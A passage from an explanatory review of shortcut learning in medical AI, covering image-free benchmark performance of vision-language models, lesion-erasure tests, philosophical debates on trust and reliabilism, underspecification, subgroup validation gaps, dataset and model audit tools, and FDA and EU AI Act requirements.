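The basic result also holds for newer models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no image. *OpenMedReason* (2026) found that three smaller commercial models kept about three quarters of theirs with blank images. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with the image would still keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

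When given no image, models still described one in more than 60% of cases on average, without expressing any doubt. In a hospital, a failed upload could then lead to a confident diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outperformed every vision-language model they compared it with, and radiologists on average. This shows how many textual cues the benchmark contains, but not that the other models relied on them, since the small model had trained on the benchmark's questions.

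One procedure for cleaning up benchmarks removes every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy test with five options, this removed 77% of the questions. Guessing by three models would remove 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, so the 77% figure overstates how many questions had a textual shortcut. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected by chance, probably because the procedure had kept the questions on which its guesses were wrong. On a general academic test, however, it still scored 67.1% after the same cleaning, which it could not have done if it ignored the images.

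In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models use particular cues. They edited questions to remove one cue at a time without changing the right answer. When the right option no longer stood out by its length, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

They also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested, with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and by 3.8 points for one with 35 billion, so the larger model relied on the marks at least as much. Part of that reliance may be legitimate, though, because an arrow also helps a reader find the right place.

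### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not what the model uses when the image is there. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, instead replaced each X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should stay the same if both patients have the finding or both lack it, and change if only one has it.

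| System | Parameters | Correct answers that changed, same status | Correct answers that changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 4 billion | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 billion | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 119 billion | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Simple classifier on pretrained image features | | 17.7% | 59.5% |

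The largest model changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding status had changed, so its answers hardly depended on the evidence. The model with 4 billion parameters did much better, and the simple classifier, which was not given the question's wording, did best. These systems also differ in training, so the table does not isolate the effect of scale, but it does show that size alone does not guarantee that a model uses the image.

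Developers can train a model to decline when an image is missing. After such training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 0.4% of questions about blank images, down from 74%. It also declined 15% of valid questions, up from 3%. When the image was of the right kind but did not match the question, the model still answered 24% of the time, down from 38%. Passing a blank-image test is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the right part of an image.

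*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Given a blank image, none reported a finding and all requested a better image. This looks like progress since *Mirage*, although the instructions here explicitly included the option of requesting one.

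The main test used 219 images with a lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour. Software erased the lesion and filled the gap with plausible tissue. In a control image, the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The researchers then calculated an evidence sensitivity gap:

ESG = P(model denies the lesion | lesion erased) − P(model denies the lesion | control edit)

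A response that declines to decide also counts as a denial. A model that always gives the same answer, or that only detects edits to the image, scores 0. A perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Still reported the erased lesion | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.34 |
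| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.34 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.76 |

The commercial models recognised more lesions than did Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. But apart from Gemini 4 Argon, the commercial models in the table were no more sensitive to whether the lesion was there. Using more computation when answering did not solve the problem either. In a smaller test, three of the commercial models still reported 37% to 66% of erased lesions under every condition, including cautionary prompts and the highest reasoning setting.

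Some of these answers may have been right, because erasing a lesion can leave traces of it. Two specialists who did not know which images were edited still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 images they judged free of it, the commercial models reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The sample is small and more radiologists are still reading the images, but poor editing does not seem to explain the whole problem. The experiment does not show which cue the models used instead.

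### Scale compared with targeted data

MedScope-4B in the last row is Qwen3.5-4B after further training on erased, control and lesion-free images. To test whether the erased and control images made the difference, the researchers also trained the model without them. After the first stage of training, the average ESG was 0.74 with these images and 0.28 without. The model's size was the same in both cases, so the difference came from training on images in which the lesion was removed but its surroundings remained.

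The improvement did not carry over to unedited images at first. Gurram and colleagues paired frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without, and calculated a similar gap between them.

| Model | Videos from four centres | Videos from another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| MedScope-4B | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| MedScope-4B-N, also trained on unedited images | 0.53 | 0.61 |
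| GPT-6 Astra | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Here Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did better than the untrained small model, which supports the view that scale and broad training help, but GPT-6 Astra did not do clearly better. With suitable training data, the small model caught up with the best commercial one, though the difference (0.61 against 0.53) could be due to chance. The researchers designed MedScope-4B-N after seeing MedScope-4B fail, but they finalized the test at the other hospital before training the new model.

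Current results therefore suggest that scale helps in some ways, but not that it removes shortcuts. None of these studies varied only model size, and companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models. Still, the strongest models often reported lesions that were no longer there, while a first round of training on 16,000 suitable images was enough to change a small model's behaviour.

Targeted data can create a new shortcut too. MedScope-4B answered "absent" on all 148 X-rays of a collapsed lung in two later tests. Its first training stage had included only 54 questions that named the condition, and the correct answer was "absent" for 80% of them, so the model had probably learned to answer from the name alone. After the researchers added X-rays from 300 patients, half of them with a collapsed lung, the model found 53 of 100 cases and gave 5 false alarms among 100 patients without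 the condition.

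## What must be shown before a model can be deployed and trusted?

Few buyers run tests like those that showed MedScope-4B was answering from the name of a condition. A hospital deciding whether to use a model relies mostly on the model's scores on past patients. Whether good scores are enough is partly a philosophical question, so people can disagree about it even if they agree about every experiment.

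### Trust and trustworthiness

People can easily trust a model that isn't trustworthy, because trust is their attitude toward the model and not a property of the model itself. In the earlier study of dog-breed classifiers, people who had neither an explanation nor a warning gave the normal model and the shortcut model the same median rating.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trustworthy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that failed trust can leave a person betrayed, whereas someone who merely relied on a thing can only be disappointed. Joshua Hatherley concludes in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. On this view, patients can ask whether the hospital and the manufacturer deserve their trust, but they can judge the model only by its reliability.

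In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a way that applies to machines. People trust a model to keep a "contract", meaning something specific they expect it to do. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted only if it depends on that ability, so that people would trust the model less if the ability declined. They also distinguish two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the model reasons in a way people accept, and extrinsic trust comes from its behaviour, such as its test results. A model that relies on a successful shortcut can gain extrinsic trust without giving people any reason for intrinsic trust.

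### A shortcut that never fails in one hospital

Imagine a hospital where doctors send every patient they suspect of having pneumonia to one scanner and everyone else to another, and their suspicions are always right. A model that recognises the scanner will diagnose every patient there correctly. It still relies on a shortcut, because it would fail at other hospitals.

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view known as reliabilism. On this view, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), under the name computational reliabilism. They assess reliability by checking and validating the program, analysing its robustness, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts, none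 of which requires following the computation itself. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the argument to medical AI.

Medicine offers some support for this position. Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If careful trials can justify prescribing a drug without that knowledge, they can perhaps justify deploying a model that no one can explain.

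The opposing view is that a model must also be right for the right reasons. One argument for it starts from a standard objection to reliabilism, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any process fits many descriptions, and its reliability depends on which one we choose. A model is always right if we describe the process as "this model in this hospital with these two scanners", but it may do no better than chance if we describe it as "this model in a hospital". Reliabilists can answer that only the conditions of use matter. But someone has to specify those conditions, and a hospital that doesn't know about the shortcut won't think to list the scanners.

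A good record also supports predictions only if the future resembles the past. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 patients, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3% for patients drawn from the same mix. That limit may not hold after the hospital replaces a scanner. The comparison with aspirin is weaker here because the way human bodies work varies much less between hospitals than scanner setups do.

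Using a model can also change the conditions that made it reliable. If doctors had used the earlier pneumonia model to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have lost the extra care that lowered their risk, and its prediction of low risk would have become wrong.

Even if nothing changes, the scanner model is useless because it only repeats what the doctors already suspected. A reliabilist can accept this, because a result can be true without being informative. Durán and Jongsma themselves say reliability is not enough to justify a doctor's acting on a result.

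The main weakness of the right-reasons view is that nobody can fully check a large network's reasons, and explanations often miss shortcuts that people don't already suspect. If applied strictly, the view would rule out almost every deep network, including some that would save lives. It is also a stricter standard than people usually apply to doctors, whose accounts of how they reached a diagnosis may be incomplete.

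The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because computational reliabilism already counts robustness as evidence. Both should therefore want to know what happens when a patient goes to the other scanner, but they differ over what to do with the answer. A reliabilist could accept a known shortcut if the hospital monitors its scanners for changes. That seems defensible if the model adds something useful, but it gives no reason to rely on a model whose cues nobody has tested.

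### Equal scores, different behaviour

Test scores are also limited because a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

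One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

dI/dt = β · I · S/N − I/D

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β is the rate of transmission and D is how long an infection lasts. Early on, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data reveal this difference but not β and D separately.

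In an invented example, β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.25 per day and D = 20 days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of people infected at the peak, which is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R where R = βD, is about 15% for the first version and 48% for the second. More data from the first weeks would barely help to choose between them.

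D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks. They trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test does not. Networks that detected eye disease scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

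An ordinary test can fail to reveal a shortcut. If a cue is misleading in only 0.5% of cases, a test of 2,000 patients will include about ten such cases. Even if a model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points for a model that is 90% accurate.

An in-distribution test shows only how well one model does on patients like those in its training data. A hospital can't assume that an updated version with the same score will behave like the old one on other kinds of patients.

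Retraining with new seeds is a useful check, but agreement between the resulting networks doesn't rule out a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut gives a *better* score on the ordinary test. In those cases, training will favour the shortcut whatever the seed, so all the networks may fail together.

### Testing elsewhere and in each group

External validation means testing a model on data from a source that was not used in training. In the example of the hospital with two scanners, the model would score perfectly on a local test, but an external test would reveal that it relies on a shortcut. The local test is still the better guide to how well the model will perform at that hospital next month, so a hospital needs both. External tests can also miss shortcuts that work at several hospitals, as the COVID-19 studies showed.

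Average results can hide large differences between groups, so validation should report results for each group separately. It must do this at more than one site because Yang and colleagues found that fairness at one hospital often does not carry over to another.

Published evidence of this kind is scarce. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched PubMed and a product register for studies of commercial radiology products published since 2010. Only 77 of 545 studies included both demographic details and results by subgroup. Osaka Metropolitan University's September 2026 press release on these findings, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), describes all 545 studies as having reported demographic data, but only 392 did.

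| | Studies |
|---|---|
| Validation studies, covering 252 products | 545 |
| Gave patient numbers by sex, age or race/ethnicity | 392 |
| Gave performance for any such subgroup | 83 |
| Gave both | 77 |
| Gave both for race or ethnicity | 8 |

The 77 studies covered 52 products. Neither more recent studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to report performance by subgroup. The review measured what researchers publish, so it doesn't show how biased the products are, although the press release's headline could suggest that it does.

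Walston and colleagues also calculated how poor a subgroup's results could be without showing up in the average. If a product finds a share S of all cases, and a subgroup makes up a share *x* of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in that subgroup is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/*x*

This assumes that every missed case belongs to the subgroup. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where 47% of patients were women. Its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. For a subgroup that makes up 14% of patients, an overall sensitivity of 86% is compatible with missing every case. (Strictly, *x* should be the subgroup's share of the ill patients, which may differ from its share of all patients.)

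Such extremes are unlikely, but a study needs many patients to rule them out. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, it needs, for each sex, roughly 139 patients with tuberculosis, or about 1,400 patients in total if 10% have the disease. Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare the sexes.

Evidence submitted to regulators has similar gaps. RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory professionals, reported on a review by Siontis and colleagues of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Information was available on sex subgroups for 28.7% of the clinical performance studies and on age subgroups for 23.2%. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with published performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products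 had published differences in performance between scanner manufacturers. One detected 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's scans and 69% on another's.

Even complete results by subgroup would show only how accurate a model is, not whether patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Just three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The model that recognises scanners would pass an accuracy test, but a trial should show that it doesn't help patients.

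### Auditing the data before training

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they train a model. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a tool for this called G-AUDIT. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&health, July 2026) reported the tool's publication. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method.

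G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, two scores:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between them, adjusted for chance.
- Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image, text or table that a model would receive. The developers train a network to predict the attribute, then measure the mutual information between its predictions and the true values on data held out from training.

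An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

Detectability can be misleading when the disease affects the image. If most malignant lesions in a dataset date from one year, a network could guess the year by recognising cancer. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks for malignant and benign images. They don't split the data by outcome when the inputs cause the outcome, because doing so would create false associations. For example, if wounds and disease are unrelated but can both kill, then among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease.

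They applied the method to a collection of 25,331 skin images, excluding those with missing attributes. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

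The riskiest attributes had nothing to do with the patient. Image size, for example, probably reflects which camera or clinic produced the image, and networks could recover it even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict the label, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. The model could still be less accurate for some skin colours for other reasons, such as a lack of examples.

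Cues with utility values this small can still harm a model. If both labels are equally common, a yes-or-no cue with a utility of 0.05 matches the label about 63% of the time. To measure the harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the data and varied how often it matched the label. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2.

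That figure is roughly the worst case for a single cue. Real cues are harder to detect than the artificial mark and rarely reverse completely, but a model can combine several of them.

G-AUDIT also found a possible indirect route to unfairness when the task was to recognise stigmatising language in patients' medical notes. For two of the three types of stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these notes were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat demographic groups differently without using race or sex directly.

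The audit can assess only recorded attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include rulers. The skin-image audit had no attribute for rulers, so it could have detected them only indirectly, for instance through the image size a clinic used.

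Scoring attributes separately can also miss combinations. In the stars and moons example, height and left-right position would each have a utility of zero, yet together they formed a perfect shortcut. An attribute with high scores may also be legitimate evidence, so experts still have to judge the results. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the approach, used hundreds of trained models to check that the approach could find nearly invisible artefacts. For a new dataset, however, the scores identify only possible shortcuts, and only tests on a trained model can show which of them it uses.

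### Auditing a trained model

ShortKit-ML is a software package that examines a model after training. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, define a possible shortcut as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E is the model's representation of an input, A is a sensitive attribute and Y is the label. In words, the representation still contains information about the attribute among people with the same diagnosis. This is a measure of encoding, and Cajas and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't prove that the model uses the attribute or harms anyone.

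The package includes more than 20 detection methods, such as probes, clustering and comparisons of error rates. The risk score is the share of methods that flag an attribute. Cajas and colleagues tested 13 methods, and three flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. The last column leaves these three out.

| Data | Attribute | Methods that flagged it, of 13 | Without the three, of 10 |
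|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Sex | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| CheXpert | Race | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 5 | 2 |
| Celebrity faces | Gender-related labels | 10 | 7 |

The evidence about race on MIMIC-CXR may be even weaker than it looks. One of the two remaining flags probably came from a frequency-based method. With 512-dimensional representations, that method also flagged every artificial dataset that had no shortcut, and at least one of the X-ray models used 768 dimensions. The probes did not detect race, although the earlier studies of chest X-rays recovered it quite well.

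Requiring several methods to agree helps prevent false alarms. In the artificial tests, there were none when at least seven of the 12 methods had to agree. But methods can share a weakness, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A buyer could reasonably use ShortKit-ML to decide what to test next, but not to reject a model for a high score or certify one for a low score. The next test might be to change a suspected cue and check whether the diagnosis changes.

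### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover a scanner that the hospital hasn't bought yet. Monitoring after release compares the model's results with confirmed diagnoses as they come in, but it takes a long time to detect a problem in a small group. Suppose a model normally finds 85% of cases of a disease, and a hospital confirms 20 cases each month, two of them in a minority group. After two and a half months the hospital has 50 cases, and the standard error of the measured sensitivity is about 5 percentage points, so a fall to 65% would stand out. Collecting 50 cases from the minority group would take about 25 months.

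Hospitals that know which cues a model relies on can watch for changes in those cues as well as for errors. A new scanner or a change in who gets an X-ray would then be a reason to retest the model before mistakes accumulate. This is a practical reason to look for shortcuts even if one accepts reliability as the standard.

Monitoring also needs reliable labels. If doctors see the model's answer before they make a diagnosis, some of its mistakes may become part of the record and later count as correct.

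### What regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers must show that a medical device is safe and effective or, in many cases, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA guidance describes the evidence the agency would like to see but isn't binding. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what to include in an application and how to design, develop, deploy and maintain AI-enabled devices. Its recommendations include reporting performance by patient subgroup, clinical site and equipment, and planning how to monitor performance after release.

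The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, including retraining, along with how it will test them and assess their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Because of underspecification, a retrained model can match the old one's average test score and still behave differently on an unfamiliar scanner, so a plan that checks only that score would miss the difference.

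The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, and developers must look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

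These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those built into regulated products, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The original Act counts medical devices among these products, so the later date probably applies to most medical AI.

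The amendments also make it easier to test for demographic shortcuts. Such tests usually require sensitive data, such as patients' race, which European privacy law protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing this data to detect bias.

Neither the AI Act nor the two FDA documents require a developer to show that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. Their provisions on representative data, subgroups and robustness can expose a shortcut indirectly, but a developer can satisfy them without changing a suspected cue to see how the model responds. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions adversarial attacks, but training a model against them can increase its reliance on backgrounds, as described earlier.

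Walston and colleagues likewise write that few rules address the use of demographic groups as shortcuts. They describe a cycle in which regulators have too little data to base rules on, and the data stay incomplete because no rule requires anyone to collect them.
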